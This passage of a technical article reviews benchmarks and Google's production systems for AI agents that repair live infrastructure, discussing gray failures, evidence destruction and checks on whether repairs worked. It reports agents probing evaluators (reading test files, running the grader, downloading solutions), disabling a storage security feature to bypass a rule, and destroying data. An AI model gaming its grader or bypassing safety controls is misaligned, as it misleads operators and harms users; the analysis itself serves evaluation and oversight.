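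Other agents fixed the key but made another server unreachable. The strongest attempts restored the data service and passed 14 of the 15 checks, failing only to remove a marker that showed the incident as still open. Just one of the 54 attempts removed it. Users would not notice the marker, but it could mislead a program that counts open incidents before deciding whether to undo a change.

Ceph is software that keeps copies of data on many disks. In one task, agents could make a Ceph cluster look healthy by repairing the rules that decide where the copies go, but still leave in place a separate setting that limited how fast each disk recovered lost copies. Of the 18 combinations, 15 left hidden settings behind in at least one attempt.

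The limit does little harm until a disk fails and the cluster has to rebuild the lost data. Rebuilding 4 terabytes, for example, takes about 11 hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than nine days if the limit reduces the speed to 5 megabytes a second. Another disk failure during that time could destroy the remaining copies. As with Google's quota bug, the metrics look healthy because nothing has triggered the fault yet.

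**A network fix that a restart erases.** A server's current network settings are separate from the saved ones it loads at startup. If an agent corrects only the current settings, service returns immediately, but the fault comes back at the next restart.

That restart may come much later. Suppose engineers install a security update six weeks after the repair and restart the server. The old network settings return and the server loses its connection. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the update caused the failure. Rolling back the update would probably require another restart, which would load the same bad settings.

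Agents rarely made this mistake in InfraBench. Sixteen of the 18 combinations had perfect average scores on the network task, and the other two averaged 0.92. Most of the 31 failed durability checks must therefore have come from other tasks.

The storage limit and the unsaved network fix are both cases of masked symptoms, where the fault is still present but no longer shows in the metrics the agent reads.

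### A diagnosis that destroys the evidence

In another task, agents had to recover data from SQLite, a database program. SQLite can record changes in a separate file, called a write-ahead log, before copying them into the main database. An agent that opened the database to see what was wrong could destroy the data it needed to recover.

SQLite's documentation explains how this can happen. When a program opens the database after a crash, SQLite reads the log from the beginning and ignores everything from the first entry with a wrong checksum (a number used to detect damage) onward. When the last program using the database closes it normally, SQLite copies the valid changes into the database and deletes the log. If the first entry is damaged, all the later changes could be lost, even if most of them were recoverable.

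The database might then open without errors and answer queries quickly, so ordinary health metrics would look fine. A rollback could recover the missing data only if someone had kept a copy of the log. Thirteen of the 18 combinations destroyed evidence during diagnosis in at least one attempt.

The agent can avoid this by copying the database and its log together before opening either. Opening the original as read-only also prevents the final cleanup. Opening a database looks like reading, but in this case it can delete a file, which is a problem for systems such as STRATUS that let diagnosis agents read but not make changes.

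### What the command audit missed

Gao and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs for dangerous actions. It flagged 27 of the 16,511 recorded commands (0.16%).

| Reason for the flag | Commands |
|---|---|
| Probing the evaluator | 22 |
| Destroying files or data | 3 |
| Bypassing a safety control | 2 |

Most of the probing commands listed or collected the benchmark's test files. One combination ran the grading script and read the files containing its score, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Nineteen of the 22 probing commands came from the database task, one of several whose files Gao and colleagues have made public. They kept these attempts in the results, so some of the scores on that task may not reflect real repair skill. An agent in production could similarly look for the check that decides whether its change stays, and might then game the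 metric.

The destructive commands included deleting a live copy of a database's data and wiping a machine so that it would rejoin its cluster. In both cases the cluster could look healthy again even though the agent had destroyed data it was supposed to preserve. In the two safety bypasses, the agent turned off a security feature across a whole storage deployment to get past one restrictive rule.

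A rate of 0.16% is weak evidence that the agents were safe. Logs were available for only 515 of the 648 planned attempts, and one combination had a log for only one of its 36 attempts. The audit kept no complete record of which commands the model had reviewed and found harmless. It also counted flags without measuring their severity, and one deletion can do more damage than many attempts to list test files.

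The audit appears to have missed most of the destructive diagnosis too. It flagged only two combinations for destroying files or data, although 13 destroyed evidence at least once. A command that opens a database does not look dangerous, so finding this kind of damage requires checking what is left afterward.

### Gray failure: when users and detectors disagree

The Pelican agents trusted a status that looked fine while users could not get their data. This was a gray failure, which *Gray failure* defines as a fault that at least one application observes but the system's own detector does not.

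This can happen because the detector and the users depend on different parts of the system. In some Azure incidents, virtual machines had severe network problems, but the detector kept receiving their heartbeats, the regular signals that show a machine is running. The heartbeats came through a program on the same physical machine and did not depend on the faulty network. Recovery began only after a user reported the problem.

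Averages can hide a fault in the same way. In an example from AWS's *Gray failures*, three applications use a service and see average response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The service acts if the overall average exceeds 60. If the first application's average rises to 70, the overall average is

(70 + 53 + 56) / 3 ≈ 59.7

The service takes no action, although the first application has become 40% slower. With 100 equally busy applications and the same starting average of 53, one could slow down by 700 milliseconds before the average reached 60. An agent that watched only this average would keep a change that made the service unusable for one customer.

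Comparing what users and detectors see also shows which InfraBench failures are gray failures.

| | The detector sees a fault | The detector sees no fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Users see a fault** | An ordinary, detected failure | Gray failure, such as the old Pelican key |
| **Users see no fault** | The system is coping with the fault | Healthy, or a fault that has not yet caused harm, such as the storage limit |

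An agent that tests the service as a user would can find the old Pelican key, but not the storage limit, which doesn't affect users until a disk fails. To find the limit, the agent would have to inspect the setting or test a recovery.

A fault can also move between these categories. A memory leak may be harmless at first, then slow down users' requests, and finally cause a crash that the detector detects. In one Azure incident, a storage server was short of capacity, but a bug hid this from the program that assigned its work. The server crashed repeatedly, and rebooting didn't fix the underlying problem. The detector eventually removed the server from service, which put more load on the other servers and caused them to fail in the same way.

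*Orchestrating Cross Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* (2025) notes that automatic responses are still mostly actions such as reboots, which leave most production problems for people to fix.

### Collecting evidence from the users of a service

*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector called Panorama, which judges whether a component is healthy by combining failure reports from different programs. Programs often handle a failed request by retrying it or using an old result, without reporting the failure elsewhere. Panorama adds code that also reports it.

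Panorama detected all 15 gray failures that the researchers reproduced from real systems, each in less than seven seconds. Existing detectors found only one, after 86 seconds. Panorama also ran for 25 hours on a system without deliberate faults and gave unhealthy verdicts only in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting.

But the programs making the reports can have problems of their own. In one test, many overloaded servers reported their leader as unhealthy, and Panorama wrongly classified it that way too. An agent relying on these reports might have undone a harmless change to the leader.

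*Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) argues that gray failures come from incomplete specifications, and that if engineers had fully defined healthy behavior, they could have built detectors for everything that mattered. This describes the Pelican case well, because "the registered key matches the server's key" is an easy requirement to write and test.

Other requirements are harder to specify. Before one AWS outage, engineers had a monitor for memory use, but it raised no alarm during a leak because accurate limits were hard to set for a changing system. The review also recommends that a system always record when it hides a fault, which is useful whether or not the requirements are easy to specify. An agent should likewise record when it works around a fault.

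### Which checks an agent could run on itself

An agent in production can safely run many immediate checks if it tests what users need instead of reading a status. After the Pelican repair, it could compare the two keys and download a file through the normal route. It should copy the data before running a diagnostic tool that might change it.

A live service already has traffic, so the agent can often check a repair under load by watching how the service handles it. Adding artificial traffic is riskier because it could cause an overload that continues after the test ends.

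The agent also has to leave a good repair alone while it monitors the system. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of those trials passed. In 340 of the failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered, for example because a queue was still emptying or damaged records remained. Another 329 failed a safety check, often because the agent made another change after the correct fix.

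Taking longer did not generally help. Agents passed 72% of the time if they finished within two minutes of their last correct action, and 19% if they took ten minutes or more. This does not show that waiting causes failures, since agents may take longer when a repair is going badly. Agents that made no further changes passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that did.

If an agent restarts a server without saving the network settings, it might lose access. It should first compare the current settings with the saved ones, which would catch the mistake without interrupting anyone.

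If a restart is still necessary, the agent should restart one server at a time and make sure the others can handle the traffic. In the earlier example of ten servers, restarting one leaves each of the others with 111 requests a second, below their limit of 120. A planned restart soon after the repair is still safer than an unexpected one six weeks later, because the agent has a fresh record of what it changed.

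Another option is to reproduce the original fault. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes a debugging system that by default asks its agent for a small test that fails before the repair and passes afterward, though the system does not enforce this. If the test could harm users, the agent should run it on a separate copy of the system, although the copy may lack the conditions that caused the fault.

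An agent can check its cleanup with little risk by listing files, settings and incident records before and after a repair. Deleting anything new is more dangerous, because another engineer may have created it in the meantime. The agent should delete only what it knows it created and report any other differences.

The agent also needs to know when its operators consider a repair finished. They could give it a closing checklist that includes incident markers, along with the intended values of important settings. Without those values, an agent that found Ceph's recovery limit could not tell whether the limit was part of the fault or a deliberate precaution.

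## Agents working among noisy and overlapping alerts

InfraBench gives an agent one job at a time on a freshly rebuilt system, but an agent in production has to judge its changes while other things go wrong. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this on live systems. SREGym adds brief, unrelated disturbances to the failure the agent has to repair, and SRE-Marathon introduces about 60 overlapping faults in an hour.

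### SREGym: the same failures with and without noise

Clark and colleagues built SREGym, which tests agents on 90 problems ranging from wrong port numbers to failing disks. In each run, the agent has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and then repair the system. A language model compares the diagnosis with a description of the real fault by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are favorable. A human expert labeled 100 diagnoses and agreed with the model on 95. Programs check the repair by examining the live system.

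Clark and colleagues ran every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with noise, meaning disturbances that were unrelated to the failure and cleared up on their own. A pod might crash and restart, some network packets might arrive late, or another program might take up a machine's processor. Two disturbances started every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, quiet → noisy | Successful repair, quiet → noisy | Both in the same run, quiet → noisy |
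|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |

Noise made every agent's diagnoses worse, but only STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 became much worse at repairs. It completed 47 fewer repairs in 270 runs with noise than in 270 runs without it, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. Claude Code completed two more with noise, which could easily be chance.

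### Did noise make STRATUS undo good repairs?

Worse diagnoses explain little of the drop. In a quiet system, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 89.2% of failures after a correct diagnosis and 61.5% after a wrong one. If noise had only made correct diagnoses rarer, the overall repair rate would have fallen to

0.515 × 89.2% + 0.485 × 61.5% ≈ 76%

It actually fell to 61.1%, because noise also lowered the two repair rates, to 77.0% and 44.3%. Most of the loss therefore happened after the agent submitted its diagnosis.

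Needless undoing is a plausible cause. STRATUS accepts a repair only if the alert has cleared, requests succeed and components are healthy. A disturbance during those checks could make a correct repair look like a failure, and the undo agent would then reverse the repair and bring back the original fault. Disturbances were active for at least two minutes in every five, so a check at a random moment had at least a 40% chance of overlapping with one. Many of them, however, would not have affected anything the checks measured.

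It is unclear from the data whether noise led this version of STRATUS to undo good repairs. Needless undoing should lead to more attempts, but under noise the average number of attempts fell from 1.88 to 1.55 after a correct diagnosis and from 3.82 to 1.61 after a wrong one. Clark and colleagues also found that the agent often ran out of time under noise, which would reduce the number of attempts whether or not it was undoing good repairs. They attribute the timeouts to extra investigation, although the agent issued fewer read commands during its repairs under noise. Claude Code, which does not use STRATUS's undo mechanism, maintained a steady repair rate. This is consistent with noise causing needless undoing in STRATUS, but does not prove it.

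Running SREGym's own repair check just before each undo would show directly how many of the discarded repairs had worked.

To avoid needless undoing, an agent could respond to a failed check by waiting a little over two minutes and repeating it before undoing anything. The disturbance would have ended by then, while a real fault would normally still be there. The wait takes time, and it would not help with noise that lasts longer. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they left out several kinds of noise that occur in production, such as unusual traffic and slow exhaustion of resources.

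### Stopping at the first anomaly

Clark and colleagues read the agents' logs and found that every agent treated the first plausible anomaly it found as the failure. In one problem, the front end of a web shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. STRATUS blamed another component's low memory limit, Claude Code blamed the system that records request traces, and neither looked at the front end. The low memory limit had always been part of the application's setup and was not part of the noise.

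Finding the right evidence did not always help. In another problem, someone had changed a database password, and a program that used the database kept crashing. The agents could see that the program reached the database over the network but could not log in, which suggests a rejected password. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still concluded that the program had run out of memory.

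An agent with this habit will have trouble judging its own changes. If it looks for trouble after a change, it will probably find some, and it may undo the change because of a disturbance that would have ended a minute later. It could also try to repair the disturbance and, when the disturbance ends on its own, wrongly conclude that the repair worked.

Successful repairs are weak evidence of a correct diagnosis too, since the agents often fixed failures that they had misdiagnosed. Repair rates were still 25 to 46 percentage points higher after a correct diagnosis. According to Clark and colleagues, agents succeeded after a misdiagnosis because they often recognized a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work, and sometimes noticed that the failure had persisted and tried something else. Restarts may account for some of the repairs that followed a misdiagnosis, because they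 made up 29% to 40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made.

When a system has had several recent changes, an agent could fix a failure this way and still record the wrong change as its cause. The next agent to read that record might then roll back a harmless release.

### Overloads with two causes

SREGym also includes metastable failures, which are overloads that continue after their trigger is gone. In one problem, a hotel-booking application receives 3,000 requests a second. Its components wait only 50 milliseconds for each other's replies and retry up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded. Because one request can become 31, the condition that Huang and colleagues derived implies that the application would need capacity for 93,000 requests a second to be certain of recovering by itself.

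Each of these problems combines an application fault with a limit on processor time or memory. The agents reliably found the application fault, which shows up in request traces and settings. They almost never found the limit, because it produces no errors of its own. No agent identified both, and the one time Codex found the limit, it then dismissed the application fault as a side effect.

Agents sometimes ended the overload by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services. When they failed, they had often inferred the wrong kind of fault from a surface symptom. In one problem, a bad setting made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. The agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, decided somebody had slowed the network between them, and tried to remove a network rule that did not exist. It never restarted the programs, so the overload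 continued.

### SRE-Marathon: sixty faults in an hour

SREGym's agents know there is a failure to repair, but in *SRE-Marathon* nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes and gives it up to 110 seconds to work, along with the full alert history and its own notes from earlier sessions. Faults arrive over 60 minutes, four times as fast at the end as at the start, followed by 30 minutes without new faults. On average, about six faults are active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11.

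The faults come from a catalog of 700. Many are changes to code or settings that look reasonable and pass the service's ordinary tests, such as a new price check that rejects anything costing less than a dollar. The agent can roll back the change, adjust a setting, restart or scale a service, or write and release a corrected version.

The researchers used three demonstration applications with 11, 20 and 41 services. In these, 39%, 47% and 76% of alerts, respectively, could have been caused by more than one active fault, because faults in different services can disturb the same requests.

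A correct rollback can look useless when one alert covers two faults. Suppose a bad payment release and a slow currency service both cause checkout errors that trigger the same alert. The agent rolls back the payment release, but the alert stays on because the currency service is still slow. If the agent judges the rollback by the alert, it might put the bad release back. It would do better to test something that only the payment release affects, such as whether a payment request sent on its own now succeeds.

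*SRE-Marathon* scores agents on three steps. The agent must group a fault's alerts into an incident, name the service and the file or setting responsible, and repair the fault. Let a, b and c be 1 if the agent succeeds at each of these and 0 if it does not. The score is then

100 × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) / 3

so naming the cause counts only if the grouping was right, and a repair counts only if both earlier steps were right. The score halves if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, but no agent did.

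Keep-agent scored highest of the ten methods, at 41.3. It groups alerts using fixed rules and calls a language model, in this case Kimi K2.5, once per session. A script without a language model came second with 33.5. An agent that grouped and explained every fault perfectly but never repaired anything would score 66.7, so even the best method may have repaired almost nothing.

Repairs were rare. The script had the highest repair rate, at 2.4%, or about four faults across three runs, and no agent based on a language model exceeded 2.3%. The agents often acted on a faulty service but applied a remedy that did not work. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, made 46 changes with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them were to services with a fault that was never repaired. Other agents changed services that had no active fault of their own, as Keep-agent did in nearly half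 of its 69 changes.

The task was hard partly because each fault stayed active for four to twelve minutes, which gave an agent two to six sessions to deal with it. In shorter runs where faults never went away by themselves, ReAct repaired 50% of them when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. The shorter runs also differed from the full runs in several ways besides load and time, so the comparison does not show how much load or time contributed. But a faulty release in production usually stays until somebody removes it, so the full runs probably understate how many faults the same agents would eventually repair.

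### Recoveries the agent did not cause

The benchmark removes each fault after a set time, and the metrics then improve regardless of what the agent has done. The agent's last action before the removal therefore always appears to have worked, even if it was useless. Suppose a fault lasts eight minutes and the agent restarts the service in each of the four sessions during that time, with no effect. The service is still failing after the first three restarts. The benchmark removes the fault after the fourth, and the service is healthy at the start of the next session.

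*SRE-Marathon* avoids crediting agents for such recoveries by recording when it removed each fault. A repair counts only if the agent changed a service the fault could affect, the symptom cleared before the fault was removed, and the symptom did not return before the fault's scheduled end. The paper's worked example covers the main cases.

| What happened | Does it count as a repair? |
|---|---|
| The agent rolled back the service, and the symptom stayed away until the benchmark removed the fault | Yes |
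| The agent restarted the service, and the symptom went away but returned before the removal | No |
| The symptom went away only when the benchmark removed the fault | No |
| The symptom never appeared, and there is no evidence that the agent corrected the faulty code or setting | No |

The rule could still count some coincidences as repairs. It credits a change to a service other than the faulty one if the fault could have affected that service, and some of the credited repairs were of this kind. Those changes may have helped, but with six faults active at once, something else may have made the symptom go away.

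In production, nobody has a list of when each fault ended. Networks recover, traffic surges pass, and other engineers fix things without telling the agent, which sees only that it acted and the alert cleared.

### Comparing an agent with inaction

An agent that repairs few faults can still have a large effect on users, because it can relieve a fault without removing it and can also cause damage. The researchers therefore counted the requests that failed or took too long in each run and divided that count by the count from a run with the same application and faults in which nobody acted.

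degradation level = D_agent / D_no-action

If 240 requests are affected when nobody acts and 120 are affected with an agent in charge, the level is 50%. If 300 are affected with the agent in charge, the level is 125%, and users would have been better off without the agent.

| Method | With Kimi K2.5 | With GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| RAG: one model call per session, based on retrieved telemetry | 150.5% | 93.5% |
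| COCA, a diagnosis method | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem, a diagnosis method | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Code | 103.1% | 80.7% |
| OpenSRE, an operations agent | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| ORBIT, an agent with a lasting record of incidents | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| Keep-agent | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 100.8% |

The script without a language model scored 111.0%. It had the highest repair rate but left users worse off than if it had done nothing. It also made the most changes, 179 in three runs, and few of them repaired anything.

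ORBIT sorted alerts and wrote reports but never changed the system, so its true level should be 100%. Its measured level was 92.8% in one set of runs and 98.6% in the other, which gives a rough idea of how far to trust these figures. This is like testing a canary setup by comparing a software version with itself. A level of 93% is therefore no evidence that an agent helped.

The chance variation may be larger than that. OpsMem with Kimi K2.5 made only five changes in three runs and had a level of 124.3%. Either those five changes did a lot of damage or the runs vary a lot by chance. With GPT-5.6 Luna, OpsMem had the best level, 77.4%, without repairing any fault while it was active. It may have eased the symptoms, or the result may be due to chance.

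The researchers also recorded only one run without action for each application. If that run had 200 degraded requests when 240 is typical, an agent that made no difference would score 120%. Several recordings would show how much the baseline varies. The RAG result of 150.5% is far enough from 100% that the agent probably harmed users, but readers can't use the table to rank agents whose levels are ten points apart.

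### What could replace the missing run

An agent in production goes through each incident only once, so it can't observe what would have happened if it had done nothing. Its readings before and after a change may show errors falling by half when they would have fallen to zero without the change. A control group could supply the comparison, but many repairs affect the whole system at once and leave no part of it to serve as a control.

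**Past incidents.** Operators can record how often each kind of alert clears without anyone acting. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its restart fixed the fault, and that a real fix would certainly clear the alert within ten minutes. If 5% of such alerts clear by themselves in that time, a cleared alert should raise the agent's estimate to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 90%

If 60% of alerts clear by themselves, the estimate should rise only to 42%. To know how often alerts clear by themselves, the agent would need a record of alerts that nobody acted on, and it can't collect one if it responds to every alert.

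For minor alerts, operators could have the agent wait ten minutes in a randomly chosen half of cases and act at once in the rest. Comparing the two groups would show how much the action helps. By the sample-size formula used for canaries, showing that a restart raises the recovery rate from 60% to 80% would take about 80 alerts in each group, which is feasible for a common alert on a large system. Doing this during serious outages would be wrong because users would suffer during the wait.

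Operators can reproduce a fault in a test system and watch it without intervening, as *SRE-Marathon* does. This works best for faults that engineers already understand. The test system would also lack the real traffic and the other faults that made the original incident hard to judge.

These methods show how a type of repair performs on average, but not what one particular repair achieved. The average is enough to stop an agent from relying on a type of repair that does nothing.

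### What newer models might change

Neither benchmark tested the strongest models available by late 2026. SREGym's published results are for Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. *SRE-Marathon* used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna because they were cheap, and kept the cost of each run below $8. Chance also affects the scores. In *SRE-Marathon*, ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on the same application with three different schedules of faults.

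Newer models do much better on SREGym-Lite, a smaller selection of SREGym's problems. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's best result on 17 faults. Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed and repaired 45.1% of them, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100%. The perfect scores come from tests of Devin by the company that makes it, but the public leaderboard also lists a perfect score for another company's agent using GPT-6 Astra. The models ran in different agents, which may account for some of the improvement.

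Seventeen faults is a small test. Even if they were a random sample, a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 16% on such faults. Many of the faults may also be easy to recognize once a program has collected the right facts. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier version of the set, with 21 faults, and no language-model agent. A program gathered evidence from the system, and a model called Jev chose the most likely cause from a list. This setup diagnosed 76.2% of cases correctly, in a median of 14.6 seconds. In one case, the program had already detected that new pods had a sixteenth of the memory their template specified, which left little to diagnose.

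Agents do worse on messier data. *ORCA-Bench*, which Traversal developed with Cornell Tech and Columbia University, gives agents 50 gigabytes of telemetry and 1,079 expert-checked incidents. The best models found the root cause only 25% of the time, and models proposed an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Rachleff and colleagues also say that agents in production still stop at the first plausible cause. They added a second agent to Devin that reads the first agent's reasoning and objects when, for example, the first agent blames a recent release only because of its timing.

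More capable models could improve *SRE-Marathon*'s repair rates by working faster. Successful repairs typically took 7 to 13 minutes, and many faults had ended by then. Better diagnosis would also help an agent tell overlapping faults apart by testing each one directly. But an agent that acts quickly on every alert would have even fewer examples of what happens when nobody acts, so its operators would have to collect that evidence deliberately.

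## Google's production agents: separating the decision from the action

Google already has agents that respond to alerts on its live systems. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes one called AI Operator, which investigates an alert, chooses a mitigation and then judges whether it worked. A separate service, Actus, carries out the mitigation. This separation limits the damage a mistaken agent can do but does much less to stop the agent from misjudging the result.

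### How AI Operator handles an alert

AI Operator runs several investigations at once, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents. Once it settles on a cause, it picks a mitigation, such as draining a cell (removing a group of machines from the load balancer so that they receive no traffic). It then waits for a predefined period and stops if the alert clears. Otherwise, it investigates again and looks for another mitigation. If it can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its safe limits, it hands the incident and its notes to an engineer.

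Google ranks autonomy from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where an agent manages the whole incident. For critical operations, AI Operator works at L2, where an engineer must approve each mitigation. For minor incidents, it works at L3 and acts without approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain how Google decides which incidents are minor.

They also do not mention undoing a failed mitigation before trying the next one. They describe rolling back an action that made things worse only at L4, which AI Operator has not reached. This could matter a lot, since undoing failed repairs greatly helped STRATUS on AIOpsLab. If AI Operator drained a healthy cell and then found the real fault elsewhere, the cell could stay out of service until somebody noticed.

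### What Actus checks

AI Operator can't run commands on the live system itself. It sends a request to Actus, which turns the request into a specific plan and checks it before doing anything:

- It runs the plan as a trial that predicts the effects without changing the system.
- It confirms that the action targets an open incident.
- It looks for other actions in progress that might conflict.
- If the risk is high or the system is behaving unusually, it lowers the request from L3 to L2, so an engineer has to approve it.

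Before draining a cell, the service also confirms that enough capacity is available and applies a global rate limit. A check like this could have helped in Amazon's 2025 outage, when automation kept removing healthy machines.

After the action, Actus polls the infrastructure to see whether the mitigation succeeded. Engineers also have a "red button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents. Pausing an action halfway can leave a system unusable, as Redshift's half-finished repairs did.

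All of these checks can pass even when the action is a mistake. Suppose an alert has a badly chosen threshold and fires while the service is healthy, and AI Operator proposes a restart. The incident is open, the trial run succeeds, nothing else is acting on the service, and the risk is low, so Actus would allow the restart. The open-incident check adds little here because the faulty alert opened the incident.

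The polling may not settle the matter either. A drain can finish without restoring service to users, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not specify whether "succeeded" means that the operation finished or that users got their service back.

### Independence of the actor, the judge and the data

An agent has an independent actor if a separate program carries out its decisions. It has an independent judge if another person or system decides whether the change worked. It has independent data if that judgment uses evidence that does not share the original alert's weaknesses. A system can have any of these without the others.

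| System | What makes the change | What judges the result | Evidence for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Mitigation agent | Separate checks | The alert, test requests and component status |
| Google's canary service (CAS) | Rollout tool | CAS, which only observes | The service's metrics, compared with a control population |
| AI Operator | Actus | AI Operator | The alert that started the incident |

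AI Operator's final verdict therefore still depends on the same alert. The rule is simple, and the predefined wait keeps the agent from checking repeatedly and accepting the first favorable result. But the alert can clear even though the underlying problem hasn't been fixed, as often happens after a restart.

A second judge would not help much if it read the same alert. If the alert clears in 20% of cases where the service is still broken, both judges would be wrong in all of those cases. If the second judge used different data and independently missed 20% of broken services, both would be wrong in only 4%. The real figure would probably be between 4% and 20%, because two data sources often share a network or a logging system.

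Google requires the agent that writes code to be isolated from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the output, so that they do not share the same bias. The same argument applies when one agent chooses a mitigation and then decides whether it worked.

### Detectr: outages found from user reports

Google also has a more independent source of data, Detectr, which uses Gemini models to find outages in social media posts, product forums and customer support messages. It discards irrelevant posts, groups related ones, removes groups that look like noise, and writes a report on each likely outage. Users may notice wrong answers or a button that does nothing when no alert has fired, and an agent can't stop their reports by editing an alert threshold.

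Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Detectr was the main way engineers learned of many outages and that it has reduced customer impact by hundreds of hours in total. They do not give the number of outages or false reports, or mention AI Operator consulting Detectr before closing an incident. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* lists customer feedback as a possible input to the anomaly detection that triggers alerts. If an alert used that feedback, the alert clearing would be better evidence of recovery.

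User reports are often slow. In *The One with Denia del Cid*, an episode of The Prodcast, the Google engineer describes a similar tool that reads support cases, which engineers sometimes took a couple of days to look at. Del Cid's team defines success as finding outages before Google's ordinary alerts do, and the tool has done this for some outages.

Even instant public posts take time to add up. Motoyama, Meeder and colleagues, in *Measuring Online Service Availability Using Twitter*, searched posts from 2009 for phrases such as "Gmail is down." They counted matching posts in five-minute intervals and compared each count with a threshold:

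Tₙ = Mₙ₋₁ + 2σₙ₋₁

M is a running average of the counts and σ is a running measure of how much they vary. The method reported an outage only when two intervals in a row reached the threshold, because reporting after one produced many false alarms. It therefore needed at least five minutes of complaints. A language model can interpret posts much better than a phrase search can, but it would still have to wait for users to post.

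The method also ignored further signs of trouble with the same service for 12 hours after reporting an outage, so an agent could not have used it to check whether a repair had worked. Recovery is also harder to see in such data than an outage. In posts about a Gmail outage, Motoyama and colleagues found "is down" next to the service's name 12,836 times and "is back" only 2,774 times. Complaints may stop because the service has recovered or because users have given up.

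Coverage depends on how many people use a service. Posts about the Gmail outage contained over 100 times as many phrases mentioning the service as posts about a Hotmail outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that the effort of complaining filters out noise, but it also filters out real problems. If one affected user in 10,000 complains, a bad repair that affects 2,000 users has only an 18% chance of producing a complaint.

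An agent should therefore reconsider its decision if complaints arrive after a repair, but it should not treat a lack of complaints as proof that the repair worked. It should also allow for false complaints, since anyone can post one.

### Grading the agents afterwards

Google has better evidence once an incident is over. Its IRM Analyzer uses engineers' chat messages, notes and commands to reconstruct what they did. Google then sorts its incident records into three levels of quality. Simple automatic rules produce Bronze records, other programs produce Silver records, and human experts verify Gold records. Google calibrates the Silver records against the Gold ones.

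Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. A language model grades their reasoning, and a program grades the mitigation they chose. The mitigation counts as correct only if it exactly matches the Gold record, including details such as which program and version to use, so an agent that just suggests "a rollback" gets no credit.

This test is strict, but it can reject a good answer. If engineers rolled back a release and the agent would have switched off the faulty feature, either action might have restored service, but the test would accept only the rollback. It can also accept a useless answer, because people verify what the engineers did, but the service might have recovered without it, like the faults in *SRE-Marathon* that ended on schedule whatever the agent had done.

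Google collects many of its Gold records when an engineer declares an incident mitigated. The system suggests which mitigations the engineer applied, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion. This saves work, but a tired engineer at the end of an outage may accept a suggestion that is only roughly right.

AI Operator can't use these records for the live decision, because it has to judge its mitigation as soon as its waiting period ends, and a record of the correct mitigation exists only after somebody has resolved the incident. The records can improve later decisions, including which types of mitigation an agent may carry out at L3. Google requires sustained and statistically significant success before it grants that permission, but it does not publish the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than 1% of the time, an agent would need 299 correct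 mitigations in a row, which only common faults could provide.

Checking whether AI Operator chose a matching mitigation also doesn't test its final verdict. The agent might choose the right mitigation but stop too early, or choose the wrong one and stop because the alert happened to clear. To measure these errors, Google would have to compare each verdict with later evidence of whether users had recovered.

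Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they do not publish its success rate, how long it waits, or its rates of false aborts and missed regressions. The effects they report are for tools that help engineers, so they don't measure how well an agent judges its own repairs. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Dashboards that gather the evidence for an incident reduced that time by about 44% for the incidents they supported.

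### More changes, shorter windows and riskier rollbacks

Google expects AI coding tools to help its engineers make up to four times as many code changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that long observation windows will then become a bottleneck. Suppose a team releases a change every four hours and watches each one until the next. With four times as many changes, it can watch each for only one hour. If the condition that triggers a fault occurs every four hours on average, the chance of seeing it during the window falls from 63% to 22%. Overlapping the windows would avoid this but make it harder to trace a fault to the change that caused it.

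Google proposes more sensitive automatic checks that evaluate a release at machine speed. These would help where the analysis is slow, but not where a problem takes time to appear, such as when customers have yet to send requests or a slow memory leak needs more than an hour to fill a machine's memory.

A rollback also becomes riskier when many changes follow the faulty one. Going back to the last good version removes all of them, including bug fixes and security patches. Google calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem, after the requests programmers make to add changes to shared code. If 2% of changes are fixes that users need, a rollback that removes nine other changes has a 17% chance of removing at least one such fix. If it removes 39 others, the chance is 55%.

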